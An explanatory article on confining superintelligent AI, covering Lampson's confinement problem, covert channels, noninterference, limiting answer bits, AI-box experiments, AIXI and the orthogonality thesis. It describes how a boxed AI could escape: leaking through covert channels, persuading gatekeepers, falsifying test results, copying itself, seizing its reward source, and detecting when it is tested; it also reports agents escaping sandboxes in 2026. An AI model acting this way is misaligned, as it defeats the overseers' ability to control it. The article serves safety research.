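# Formal Characterisation and Confinement of Superintelligent AI

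## What the proposal says and the terms it uses

Formal characterisation and confinement is a proposal for controlling very advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with mathematics and computer security. In the formal half, researchers specify exactly what an AI system is and what it must never do, then try to prove that it cannot do those things. In the confinement half, they run the system inside a container, which consists of hardware, software and working procedures that limit what the system can affect and whom it can inform. Both halves are meant mainly for superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field.

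Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) present the most ambitious version of the proposal's formal half in *Provably safe systems*. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible, and that cheap, reliable hardware can check a finished proof. People could therefore demand a proof of safety from an AI system they neither understand nor trust, and check that proof without first determining the system's goals.

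On confinement, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, use "containment" to mean the barriers that prevent an unsafe system from taking actions such as falsifying its test results or copying itself to other machines while people are still studying it. They think disconnecting the system from the network is not enough, because it could still interfere with the tests, the monitoring and the hardware it runs on.

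The two halves of the proposal depend on each other. Until someone states exactly what may cross a container's boundary, nobody can tell whether the container has failed, let alone prove that it won't. Similarly, a guard ordered to let nothing dangerous through can't tell whether a particular parcel breaks the rule, whereas a guard allowed to pass only single-page letters can tell immediately.

The dependence also runs the other way, because the AI system itself is hard to verify formally. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" for easy formal verification. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Casper and Mindermann (2026) judge that formal methods cannot yet give strong assurance about how the most advanced models behave. If nobody can check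 a system's aims, something outside the system has to limit the damage it can do. Containers are ordinary software, which people already know how to specify and can sometimes verify.

### The terms

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) uses "superintelligence" for an AI system that is "significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects". A pocket calculator doesn't qualify, because it outperforms people only at arithmetic. A superintelligence would be better than the best accountant at accounting and the best negotiator at negotiation. It would also know more about security than the people who designed its confinement, which makes it particularly difficult to confine.

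*Confinement* means running an AI system so that it can affect or inform the outside world only through permitted channels. A prisoner who talks to visitors through glass, and whose letters are read by a censor before they go out, is confined in this sense. The *container* is whatever enforces these limits. In the prison, it includes the walls, the glass, the censor and the visiting rules, so a careless censor is a flaw in the container, just as a crack in the wall is.

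Babcock and colleagues use "containment" and "boxing" as synonyms for confinement. Barrett and Baum use "confinement" only for restrictions built into the AI system's own hardware or software, and "containment" to also include outside measures, such as other AI systems that restrain the dangerous one. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) lists boxing under "capability control", a class of control methods described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

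*Alignment* means making the system's own aims acceptable instead of limiting what the system can do. Hiring an honest cashier is like alignment and locking the till is like confinement, and most shopkeepers do some of each. But two cashiers who both give correct change today may behave very differently when left alone with an open till. Casper and Mindermann describe the same gap between behaviour and goals in AI research. A common definition of alignment covers an AI system's goals and values as well as its behaviour, but scientists largely do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's leading systems have. In practice, much of the research aims only to get the behaviour right.

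### Testing, specification and proof in a lift

A program that controls a lift can illustrate the remaining terms. Suppose the car must never move with its doors open. That requirement is close to a *formal specification*, an exact statement of what a system must or must not do. "The lift should be safe" is not one, because two engineers could watch the same lift and disagree about whether it complies.

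The programmer wants a buzzer to sound when someone holds the door too long, so the program tracks the door with a number *n* that can run from 0 to 255. The program sets *n* to 0 when the door locks and to 1 when the door opens, which it allows only while the car stands still. Ten times a second, it reads the door sensor and adds 1 to *n* if the door is still open. When somebody calls the lift, the car starts only if *n* is 0.

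Testing means running the program and watching what it does. A tester opens the door, presses the call button and sees the car stay where it is. The tester repeats this a thousand times, holding the door open for up to twenty seconds, and the lift passes every time. But the counter *n* can't go above 255, so it goes back to 0 when the program adds 1 more. After the door has been open for 25.5 seconds, *n* is 0, and for a tenth of a second the program treats the open door as locked. If a passenger is dragging a sofa through the doorway and someone upstairs presses the button in that tenth of a second, the car starts. Twenty-second tests can't find this fault, however many the tester runs. A tester who held the door open for minutes and pressed the button at random moments would catch it about once in 256 tries.

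A proof works on the rules of the program and covers every situation those rules allow. It needs an *invariant*, a statement that is true when the lift is switched on and that no step of the program can make false:

$$(\text{door open} \Rightarrow n > 0)\ \text{ and }\ (\text{car moving} \Rightarrow \text{door locked})$$

The statement means that *n* is above zero whenever the door is open, and that the door is locked whenever the car is moving. It holds at the start, when the car is standing still, the door is locked and *n* is 0. The engineer then checks each step in turn, assuming that the statement held just before it.

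- The door locks. *n* becomes 0, which is allowed with a locked door.
- The door opens. The car is standing still, and *n* becomes 1.
- The car starts. *n* must be 0, so by the first part of the invariant the door cannot be open.
- The car stops. Nothing else changes.
- The program reads the sensor while the door is open. *n* goes up by 1, except that 255 goes to 0, and now the door is open with *n* at zero.

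The proof fails at the last step, which shows where the fault is. The fix is to keep *n* at 255 once it gets there. Every step then preserves the invariant, so it holds after any sequence of events. *Formal verification* is a proof of this kind, usually checked by a machine, that a model of a system meets its specification. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, automates much of the checking.

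*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) ranks safety guarantees by how many hostile situations each one covers. An empirical guarantee covers the inputs that somebody tried. A distributional guarantee covers a stated population of inputs, such as the behaviour of a lift's typical passengers. A universal guarantee covers every possible input, and Moon and Varshney reach it only by proof. Casper and Mindermann report that AI models can now often detect when they are being tested. This makes the test results less trustworthy, which is a further reason to want a universal guarantee for AI systems.

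A system can be proved to meet a specification that is itself wrong. A lift that never moves satisfies the simple rule about doors. The rule is also stricter than the law. The European Union's *Directive 2014/33/EU* (2014) forbids a lift car to start in normal operation unless all landing doors are shut and locked, but it permits landing movements with the doors open, in specified zones and at a controlled levelling speed. A lift proved to follow the simple rule could not level itself at a floor with its doors open. Casper and Mindermann distinguish validation, which means checking whether the specification meets the needs of users and society, from verification, which means checking whether the system meets the specification. People must still judge the specification, even when mathematics can settle whether the system meets it.

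The proof applies to a model of the lift, and the real lift can behave differently. If the door sensor jams and keeps reporting that the door is locked, the lift will move with its door open, even though the theorem about the program is still true. The *trusted base* is everything that must work correctly for a proved guarantee to hold in the real system. For the lift, it includes the sensor, the wiring, the motor, the processor, the software that checked the proof and the written rule itself.

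Moon and Varshney list the trusted base for a container they verified. It includes the policy the container enforces, the tools that checked the proof, and the assumption that every outside effect of the AI system passes through the interface they modelled. It does not include the AI model or its training. That omission is much of the appeal of proving things about containers, but it means that a great deal depends on the assumption about the interface.

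### Three claims that need separate evidence

Whether a system is safe, whether its container holds, and whether confinement is wise policy are separate questions, though arguments about confinement often conflate them. A harmless system is safe even if it can escape, and a secure container can hold a system that is still dangerous. Neither the system's safety nor the container's security settles whether confinement is wise policy.

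Barrett and Baum illustrate the difference between the first two claims with a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to show which combinations of failures lead to an accident. In their tree, a superintelligence causes a global catastrophe only if six conditions are all met. One condition is "Containment fails", and another, on a separate branch, is that human attempts to make the system's goals safe fail. Either containing the system or making its goals safe is therefore enough to prevent the catastrophe.

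Multiplying separate estimates of the risk that a system has harmful aims and the risk that its container fails would be a mistake, because a harmful system may cause the failure. Suppose that one system in ten has harmful aims and one container in a hundred fails. If the failures were unrelated to the systems' aims, a harmful system would escape in one case in a thousand. If harmful systems caused all the failures, the figure would be one in a hundred. A container's good record with harmless systems is therefore weak evidence that it would hold a harmful one.

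An AI can be unsafe even in a container it cannot escape. Any useful container lets something out, if only answers to questions, and a person can act on a bad answer that came through a permitted channel. Moon and Varshney say their method cannot guarantee truthfulness or non-deception, because these depend on what a message means, not on which boundary it crosses.

The policy claim needs evidence about people and institutions as well as machines. Babcock and colleagues worry that researchers would break something critical to get round a container if it were too awkward to use. Barrett and Baum say some projects might not use containment at all, because the developers cannot, think it would not work, or want their system to have the upper hand. They also cite an argument by Goertzel and Pitt that connecting an AI system to the world could sometimes increase safety, and they note that "confinement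 does not necessarily increase safety". Someone can accept that a container works and still oppose relying on it. Babcock and colleagues come close to this position, because they regard containment as a tool for testing and developing systems with better safety properties, not as a long-term solution.

### Why plan for harmful aims, and why now

A designer can plan for harmful aims without believing that a system has them. One reason to take such aims seriously is the thesis of "basic AI drives", which holds that almost any goal gives an advanced system grounds to protect itself and acquire resources. For example, a system built only to play chess well would play better with more computers. Babcock and colleagues add that assuming harmful aims is useful even if the thesis is false, because it sets an upper bound on the difficulty of the problem. A container that holds a system trying to escape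 should also hold one that is merely faulty or that an outsider has hijacked. Engineers in other fields reason in the same way. Moon and Varshney give the example of a nuclear reactor's control rods, which drop under gravity when active control is lost, and the European Union requires that the device preventing a lift car from falling be independent of the ropes that hold the car up. The drawback of planning this way for AI is that a harmless system has to work under unnecessary restrictions.

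Nobody had built a superintelligence by December 2026, but during that year OpenAI agents, programs that take actions as well as answer questions, escaped from sandboxes, the standard containers for untrusted programs, and carried out cyberattacks on outside systems. Casper and Mindermann reported in July that AI agents could operate a user's whole computer, and that new models had raised the number of real-world vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1000%. Containers consist largely of software, so skill at finding vulnerabilities directly affects whether they hold. In November the independent evaluator METR estimated that models at the AI company Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as a year or so earlier, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The forecasting group Sentinel now expects superhuman AI in about 2028. Babcock and colleagues argued in 2017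 for starting early because a secure system takes time, repeated revision and review by many independent experts, and Sentinel's forecast leaves a year or two for that work.

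## Confining programs and the first AI boxes, 1973 to 2009

Computer scientists first studied confinement as a problem with hired software. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs a "service", meaning a program that belongs to someone else. A service that calculates income tax, for example, needs the customer's income, but the operating system can stop it from reading anything else. If the service miscalculates the tax, the customer has the wrong figures as evidence and can demand compensation, but if it passes the income to its owner, the customer will probably never know.

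Lampson set out to prevent leaks of that second kind by any program, including one written to leak. A confined program need not work properly. It may get stuck trying to send something out, as long as nothing gets out.

### How a program leaks

The service could leak the income in obvious ways, such as storing it until the owner next runs the service, writing it to a file the owner can read, or sending the owner a message. Other leaks are harder to spot. The owner has to see the bill, so the service could charge a penny more when the income is high. The service also affects how fast the whole computer runs, and another program on the same machine can detect a slowdown.

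Lampson sorted these paths into three kinds. *Storage channels* are operating system data that the service can change and an unconfined program can read. *Legitimate channels* are intended outputs, such as the bill. *Covert channels* are effects that nobody intended to carry information, such as the load on the machine, which other programs can observe.

Weakening a covert channel slows it but doesn't close it. Lampson pointed out that as long as the service has any effect on the machine, a suitable code can carry a message reliably through any amount of noise.

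Storage channels are easier to block, but they can be hard to recognise. In one of Lampson's examples, the service only opens files and writes nothing, but the operating system's record of which files are open can store a message.

### Lampson's rules

A confined program must keep no memory between uses. If it meets that condition, forbidding it to call any other program is enough to stop every leak. Lampson named this rule total isolation and thought it impractical, because even reading a file means calling the operating system.

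A looser rule, transitivity, lets a confined program call other programs as long as each is either trusted or confined. The operating system does the confining and cannot itself be confined, so the customer has to trust it.

The remaining channels are the bill and the load on the machine. Lampson's rule for these was masking, which means that the customer, not the service, decides what goes into them. Businesses already do this for bills whenever they send a purchase order. The customer works out the charge from a published price list, and the service can refuse the job. For covert channels such as the load on the machine, the operating system has to make the program's visible behaviour match what the customer specified, perhaps by slowing it down or adding unnecessary disk activity. This can be inefficient, so a customer who can tolerate a small leak may prefer to limit how much information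 the covert channels can carry.

The operating system has to block every channel, which means that all of them must first be found. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify them all in a system of even moderate complexity, and the examples in the note were only the ones Lampson had been able to think of. This is a serious weakness if the confined program is a superintelligence, which might think of others.

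### Noninterference

In *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), Goguen and Meseguer started from the observer instead of the channel. They asked whether anything the confined party does can change what a person outside can see.

They describe a system as a machine with users, commands and states. Each command moves the machine from one state to another, and an output function gives what each user sees in each state. Let $w$ be a history of the machine, meaning the full list of commands in order and who gave them. Let $\mathrm{view}_u(w)$ be what user $u$ sees after that history. For a group of users $G$, let $p_G(w)$ be the same history with all of that group's commands struck out. Then $G$ does not interfere with a second group $G'$ if

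$$\mathrm{view}_u(w) = \mathrm{view}_u(p_G(w)) \quad \text{for every history } w \text{ and every user } u \text{ in } G'.$$

This means that $G'$ sees exactly what it would have seen if $G$ had never used the machine. Two histories that differ only in what $G$ did must therefore look the same to $G'$, because deleting $G$'s commands from either leaves the same history. In the military systems that motivated much of this work, $G$ contains "high-level" users who handle secrets and $G'$ contains "low-level" users who must not learn them, so changing the high-level inputs must not change what the low-level users see.

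When the test is applied to the tax service, the income is the high-level input and the number of pages in the tax return is a low-level one. The customer sees the tax, and the owner sees only the bill.

```
tax  := income * 0.2
bill := 5 * pages
```

For a three-page return, the bill is 15. Raising the income from 40,000 to 140,000 raises the tax from 8,000 to 28,000 and leaves the bill at 15. The same is true of any other two incomes, so this program passes. Adding one line makes it fail:

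```
tax  := income * 0.2
bill := 5 * pages
if income > 100000 then bill := bill + 1
```

Now the bill is 15 for the first income and 16 for the second. The program never copies the income into the bill, but an owner who knows the price list can tell whether the customer's income is above or below 100,000.

The fault appears only when somebody compares two runs, because a bill of 16 isn't suspicious by itself. Noninterference therefore differs from a rule such as "a lift must never move with its doors open", which a single bad journey can break. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* states that security "cannot be captured by simply outlawing certain behaviours". It adds that the usual way of developing a program, by filling in a specification step by step, tends not to preserve security properties. For example, if a specification allows a bill of either 15 or 16, a programmer who chooses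 16 only for high incomes has followed the specification but created a leak.

A proof about a design applies to the running program only if the code satisfies the design, so Goguen and Meseguer wanted a second proof showing that it does. Engineers later proved a form of noninterference for the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel. According to SRI, the research institute where Goguen and Meseguer worked, their theory has been quite successful as a foundation for military security policies.

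The definition does not solve Lampson's difficulty with unknown channels, because designers still have to identify each channel and count it as an output. If the last line of the failing program instead paused for one second when the income was high, the bill would be 15 either way and the program would pass, but an owner with a stopwatch could still tell whether the income was high. The same program would fail if the designers counted the finishing time as an output. Goguen and Meseguer assume that the output function includes everything the system reveals to its users, and they acknowledge that people may learn things in other ways.

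They also leave out faulty equipment, impostors and secrets that a user can infer from permitted information. They divide security work into four stages: finding out what a community needs, stating those needs formally, modelling the system and verifying the model, which is the only purely mathematical stage.

### Counting the bits in an answer

Strict noninterference would make a boxed AI useless, since nothing it did could affect what anybody read. Goguen and Meseguer also define a weaker policy, *channel control*, under which two groups can affect each other only through a named set of commands. For a boxed AI, that set might contain one command for receiving a question and one for submitting an answer. The policy places no limit on what an answer contains.

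A designer can limit the information in an AI's answers by making it choose each one from a fixed menu. A choice among $k$ options carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A choice among eight options carries at most three bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one option in eight. A series of 1,000 such answers can take $8^{1000} = 2^{3000}$ forms, so it carries at most 3,000 bits, or 375 bytes, which is enough for a short paragraph of plain text.

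The limit holds however clever the system is, and a designer can use it to work out what could leave and how quickly. To send out a one-gigabyte copy of itself, the AI would need about 2.7 billion answers, or 85 years at one answer a second. But a four-digit bank code has only 10,000 possible values, or a little over 13 bits, so five answers would be enough to leak it. Lampson thought a restricted form of bill could cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", which might still be enough to give away the code.

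The designer must also count every difference a reader can see. If the AI may decline to answer, there are nine possible outcomes instead of eight, and the total for 1,000 questions rises to about 3,170 bits. If it has eight options but can also choose to reply early or late, each reply carries four bits and the total is 4,000. Releasing the replies at fixed times removes the extra 1,000 bits, much as Lampson wanted the operating system to smooth out a program's effect on the machine.

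Counting bits leaves out what they cause a reader to do. Suppose an engineer asks whether a bridge can bear a heavy lorry and will send the lorry across if the answer is yes. A wrong answer is only one bit long, but the lorry may end up in the river, whereas three thousand bits of dice rolls would harm nobody. Lampson's customer wanted to keep data private, so the amount that escaped was a reasonable first measure of the damage. It is a poor measure for someone worried about what an AI might cause to happen.

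A short menu does help with this second worry, for a different reason. Somebody can work out beforehand what the reader will do on seeing each of the eight options, and remove any that would have intolerable consequences if wrong. Nobody can do that for every possible page of free text. Even with the menu, the check becomes harder over a long series of questions, because each answer can influence what people ask next.

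### From sealed laboratories to boxed minds

*Engines of Creation* (Drexler, 1986) discussed containment prominently, but for assemblers rather than AI systems. Assemblers were hypothetical machines that would build objects molecule by molecule and could in some cases copy themselves. Drexler feared that a hardy self-copying machine might overrun the living world in days. He therefore proposed that researchers experiment with such machines in sealed laboratories the size of a thumb, which they would control from an ordinary computer. Layers of sensors and diamond would surround a work space no wider than a human hair, and any attempt to break through would set off a charge that burned the contents. After a public review, people could make a useful design outside the laboratory with machines restricted to making approved products.

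The laboratory lets information out and keeps objects in, and the physical odds of containing the objects are very good. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* compares a centimetre of wall around a machine a thousandth of a millimetre across to a wall kilometres thick around a person. Drexler also expected simple self-copying machines to be unintelligent and not designed to escape. Neither advantage carries over to a superintelligence that answers questions, because it is intelligent and the information its container is built to release may be what is dangerous.

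For AI, Drexler's chapter relied mostly on other safeguards. Developers would build each system from many independent parts that could correct one another's mistakes, and use AI systems to "check and balance one another". Drexler also counted speed as a safety advantage, because systems that thought a million times faster than people would have more time for second thoughts.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, used the same factor of a million to argue the opposite. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, credited Drexler with the view that people could hold superhuman machines under rules or physical confinement, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge thought confinement "intrinsically impractical". He compared the machine to a person locked in a house, with only limited communication with masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some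 years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free.

At that ratio, a year for the prisoner lasts about 32 seconds for the masters, and an hour's meeting among them gives the prisoner 114 years to prepare. But a prisoner with eight permitted answers still has only eight after a century of thought, despite having had longer to choose. Thinking faster also doesn't make the masters reply sooner. If they take a minute, the prisoner waits almost two years to learn how they received the last message, and may have little new evidence to think about in the meantime. Vinge's argument is strongest against a box that lets out free text, where there are vastly more possible messages than anyone could review and a century of searching might turn up a very persuasive one.

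Vinge called a mind that was merely fast "weakly superhuman". A strongly superhuman mind would also think better, and he doubted that speed alone was enough for that: a thousand years of a dog's thinking probably wouldn't add up to any human insight. The house arrest story concerns only the weak kind, so a real superintelligence might be harder to confine than the story implies. But the story is an analogy, and Vinge offered no experiment or proof to support it.

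Vinge also doubted that building rules into the machine's mind would work. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that competition would favour the unrestricted machine. The same objection applies to a box that limits an AI to a menu of eight answers. The box may be secure, but a rival will get more work out of an AI that writes whole reports.

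In 2002, Yudkowsky, who writes about AI, informally tested the claim that an AI could talk its way out. He played a boxed AI in two text-chat role-plays and reported that both human gatekeepers agreed to release it. He later reported one win and two losses in three more games. The players kept the conversations secret, so outsiders cannot tell what changed the gatekeepers' minds or whether it would work on a guard with something real at stake. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

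A gatekeeper who can open the box is part of the trusted base, and so is anyone who acts on the answers. Under Lampson's transitivity rule, a confined program may call only what is trusted or itself confined. If giving advice to a person counts as a call, then a reader whom the AI might mislead would have to be confined too, at least until somebody had checked the advice. Lampson did not need to go that far, because the hired program's owner only wanted to read the customer's data. The difficulty arises when an AI system takes the place of the hired program, as in Yampolskiy's restatement of Lampson's problem in the 2010s.

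## Mathematical definitions of an artificial intelligence, 2000 to 2026

Lampson's rules confined a hired program whatever it was written to do, so the customer didn't need to know anything about it. Someone building a container for a superintelligence would want to know more, starting with what the most capable possible program would do and how close a real program comes to that. Since 2000, researchers have proposed exact mathematical definitions of both.

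The definitions use a loop from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. At each step an *agent* takes an action. The *environment*, meaning everything outside the agent, then returns an observation and a number called the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible.

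Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defend the use of rewards by comparing machines with animals. Experimenters cannot explain a task to a rat, so they guide it with food. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that this makes failure ambiguous, since the rat may have been unable to solve the task or may never have worked out what it was.

A small game shows how the loop works. An agent faces two levers for ten rounds. In each round one lever pays 0.1 and the other pays nothing, so the most it can earn is 1. Three environments are possible:

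- *Left*: the left lever pays every time.
- *Right*: the right lever pays every time.
- *Alternating*: the right lever pays in round one, the left in round two, and so on in turn.

### AIXI, an ideal agent

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, introduced the ideal agent AIXI in 2000. AIXI combines reinforcement learning with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains. It initially assumes only that some program could generate its environment. It gives every such environment, including those that involve chance, a starting weight, or *prior*. In the simplest version, environment $\mu$ has the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so AIXI favours simple explanations, in line with Occam's razor.

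AIXI then follows the policy with the highest expected reward, averaged over all the environments by weight:

$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V(\mu,\pi)$$

Here $V(\mu,\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, and "arg max" means the policy that makes the sum largest.

Suppose the shortest programs for *Left*, *Right* and *Alternating* are 2, 3 and 5 bits long. (Real ones would be longer.) Their weights are then 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A miniature AIXI that considers only these three games presses left first, because *Left* has 8/13 of the total weight. A win rules out the other two games, and the agent keeps pressing left. A loss rules out *Left*, and the agent presses right because *Right* has four times the weight of *Alternating*. A second loss leaves only *Alternating*, and the agent wins the remaining eight rounds. It therefore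 earns 1 in *Left*, 0.9 in *Right* and 0.8 in *Alternating*.

No computer can run the full AIXI. Calculating the weight of an environment requires determining which short programs generate it, but some programs run for a very long time before they produce anything, and others run forever without producing anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish. A computer can improve its estimate of the weight by running more candidates for longer, but it can never rule out that a short program still running will finish and change the answer. Hutter also defined a computable version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs up to a set length and running time. It is still far too slow to be practical, because each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs to try.

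Nobody can build AIXI, but it is useful to a container's designer. Its aim is known exactly, unlike those of today's systems, yet it would still need confining. The reward comes from a device or person in the environment. If AIXI's actions can reach that source, taking it over may bring more reward than doing the task, and the formula does not distinguish between reward gained in these two ways. Researchers have since used AIXI-like models to design boxed agents with less reason to interfere with the outside world.

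### A score for intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted a scale on which people, dogs, robots and chatbots could all be placed. An IQ score would not do, because it compares a person with a group of other people, and machines might outperform any such group by many orders of magnitude. They defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned that into a formula:

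$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V(\mu,\pi)$$

$\Upsilon$ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the score of the policy $\pi$. $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. This limit prevents any one environment from dominating the score through very large rewards. $V(\mu,\pi)$ measures how well an agent following $\pi$ does in the environment $\mu$, and $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is that environment's weight in the sum. AIXI maximises this sum, so it has the highest score by definition.

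Two simple agents can be scored on the lever games. The Mule always presses left. The Switcher starts on the left, keeps the same lever after a reward and changes levers after a failure.

| Environment | Weight | Mule earns | Switcher earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Left* | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| *Right* | 1/8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| *Alternating* | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0 |

The Switcher earns nothing in *Alternating* because it is always one round behind. The scores are:

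$$\Upsilon(\text{Mule}) = \tfrac{1}{4}(1) + \tfrac{1}{8}(0) + \tfrac{1}{32}(0.5) \approx 0.266$$

$$\Upsilon(\text{Switcher}) = \tfrac{1}{4}(1) + \tfrac{1}{8}(0.9) + \tfrac{1}{32}(0) \approx 0.363$$

The miniature AIXI scores 0.388, the highest score possible with these weights.

The universal intelligence measure is a weighted sum over infinitely many environments, and nobody can compute the weights exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a computer can approach the true value without ever reaching it. They built a practical test that samples random programs from a small programming language and averages an agent's results.

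The weights have also drawn criticism. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weighting. This criticism has force because two explanations can fit the evidence equally well without the shorter one being more likely. The weighting also makes success in trivial environments count heavily, so most of the Mule's score comes from the one game it can't lose.

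### How far the score depends on the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Theorists call the language, together with the idealised computer that runs it, the *reference machine*. Suppose a different reference machine has a built-in instruction for taking turns, so that *Alternating* needs only 3 bits while *Right* needs 5. The Mule now scores 0.313 and the Switcher 0.278, so their order has reversed even though neither agent has changed.

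The choice of reference machine matters little for prediction alone. A translator with a fixed length of $c$ bits lets one machine run programs written for another, so no program's length changes by more than $c$ bits and the number of extra mistakes is limited. Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that no comparable limit applies to intelligence scores. For any computable policy, however poor, some reference machine gives it almost the highest possible score. An AIXI built on one machine can also get almost the lowest possible score on another.

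Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes three priors that make these agents fail badly. The *indifference prior* applies to an agent that counts rewards only over a fixed number of steps. Its reference machine adds a code to the start of each environment's program. The code swaps some of the agent's actions for others. For every environment that rewards going left, there is then another with equal weight that rewards going right, so all policies look equally good to the agent. The construction fails if the agent starts to count rewards from later steps while the machine stays the same.

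The *dogmatic prior* makes AIXI stick to a policy chosen in advance, as long as that policy's expected reward doesn't fall too close to zero. In a modified lever game, left always pays 0.05 and right always pays 0.1, but the prior gives 99% of its weight to a false environment in which pressing right once stops all payment for good. Pressing left for ten rounds guarantees 0.5, while pressing right has an expected value of at most 0.01, because it pays only in the remaining 1% of cases. The agent therefore presses left and receives 0.05. Since it would receive the same amount in either environment, it gets no evidence against the false one and never tries the better lever.

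AIXI*tl* acts only on estimates of reward that it can prove. The *Gödel prior* leaves it with no provable estimates, so it takes no action.

More exploration can help with dogmatic false beliefs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recommends Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to the weights, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Such an agent eventually takes the right action. However, a confined agent that explores may also try actions its designers don't want.

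The score is still exactly defined on any one reference machine, and AIXI still learns to predict the results of the actions it actually takes. Comparing agents over a specific list of environments can also give a result that holds for any weights. For example, the miniature AIXI earns at least as much as the Mule and the Switcher in all three lever games, so it scores at least as high as both under any weights. But Leike and Hutter proved that no agent has such an advantage over another across all computable environments, because for every policy there is some environment that favours it.

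An agent that leads by a factor of more than $2^{2c}$ also stays ahead after a change of machine, because each weight can change by a factor of at most $2^c$. But even with a translator of only 100 bits, the required lead is a factor of about $10^{60}$, which is far too large to be of practical use.

A low general score therefore does not show that a system is too weak to escape its container. Designers have to test the specific abilities it could use to get out, such as finding flaws in software.

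### The space of minds and the independence of goals

In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) considers all possible minds together instead of scoring one agent at a time. He argues that if minds are entirely physical, accurate software simulations of animal and human minds must be possible. The space of minds is then the set of programs that would show intelligence if given a suitable body.

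Every program is a finite string of bits, so someone could list them all, starting with the one-bit strings, then the two-bit strings and so on. Each program's place in the list is a whole number, which makes the set *countable*. It is also infinite, since adding one more memorised number to a mind gives a different mind. *Artificial Fun* (2016) reports Yampolskiy's further result that a fixed procedure could generate all minds one after another.

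In practice, nobody could search the list. There are about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ strings of up to 100 bits, and 100 bits hold only about twelve letters. Someone who had the list would still have to find out which programs were intelligent and what each would do.

*Artificial Fun* concludes that most possible minds are more intelligent than human ones, because human minds can run only a limited number of the possible algorithms. This doesn't follow, because "most" has no clear meaning until someone chooses a way to draw from an infinite list of minds, and no way is obviously fair. With AIXI's weights, the shortest programs would dominate, and few of them do anything clever. Engineers also don't pick programs at random. A designer therefore can't use the space of minds to estimate how likely a system is to have harmful aims. But human minds fill only a tiny part of that space, which removes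 one reason to expect a system to have human aims.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, defended Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. Armstrong allowed for exceptions, such as a goal too complex for the system to hold or a goal of being stupid.

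Part of the case comes from ideal agents like AIXI, whose definitions do not specify the reward. In the lever games, a designer can reverse the miniature AIXI's aim so that it tries to earn as little as possible. It reasons exactly as before, then presses the lever it expects to give no reward. It earns 0 in *Left*, 0.1 in *Right* and 0.2 in *Alternating*, for a score of 0.019, the lowest any agent can get. With its original aim, the same skill produces the highest score. A very low score may therefore come from a capable agent pursuing a goal other than the reward. This is a serious possibility because AI models can often tell that they are being tested.

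Armstrong also argued from machines that people might build. Someone could ask an oracle AI, a confined system that only answers questions, how best to achieve some goal. A second machine that carried out the answers would then pursue that goal with the oracle's full intelligence. Anyone who denies the thesis must explain why nobody could ever build such a pair for certain goals, however much money and time they had. The wide range of aims among clever people also supports the thesis.

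Some philosophers reply that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover moral truths and want to act on them. To refute Armstrong's thesis, this would have to be true of nearly every possible design, including a machine that knows the moral truths and has no motive to follow them. A more modest objection is that the thesis concerns only what is possible, and training might still tend to produce decent aims along with high ability. This is compatible with the thesis, but it matters for judging how much risk a given system poses. The designer needs separate evidence about the system's aims, because they cannot be inferred from its intelligence or test scores.

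### What the models leave out

AIXI and the Legg–Hutter measure assume that the agent and its environment interact only through the agent's actions and the observations and rewards it receives. A container is an attempt to impose the same restriction on a real system. Because the definitions assume this restriction, a proof about such an agent cannot show whether its container will hold.

A real AI system is part of its environment. It runs on hardware that takes time, uses electricity and gives off heat. The AIXI model leaves these effects out, although covert channels depend on them. The hardware can also fail or be switched off. AIXI can predict that its rewards will stop, but it plans as if it will still choose every future action by the same rule.

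AIXI also has unlimited computing power, so unlike a real system it has no use for more. It also cannot represent itself accurately. It considers only environments that a program can generate, and no program can generate AIXI, so none of these environments contains an exact copy of it. This is a handicap when other agents try to predict what it will do.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* tries to close this last gap. Its agents predict their own actions as well as their observations, and so learn about themselves as part of the world. That brings the theory closer to a real system, but it doesn't describe the hardware or its flaws.

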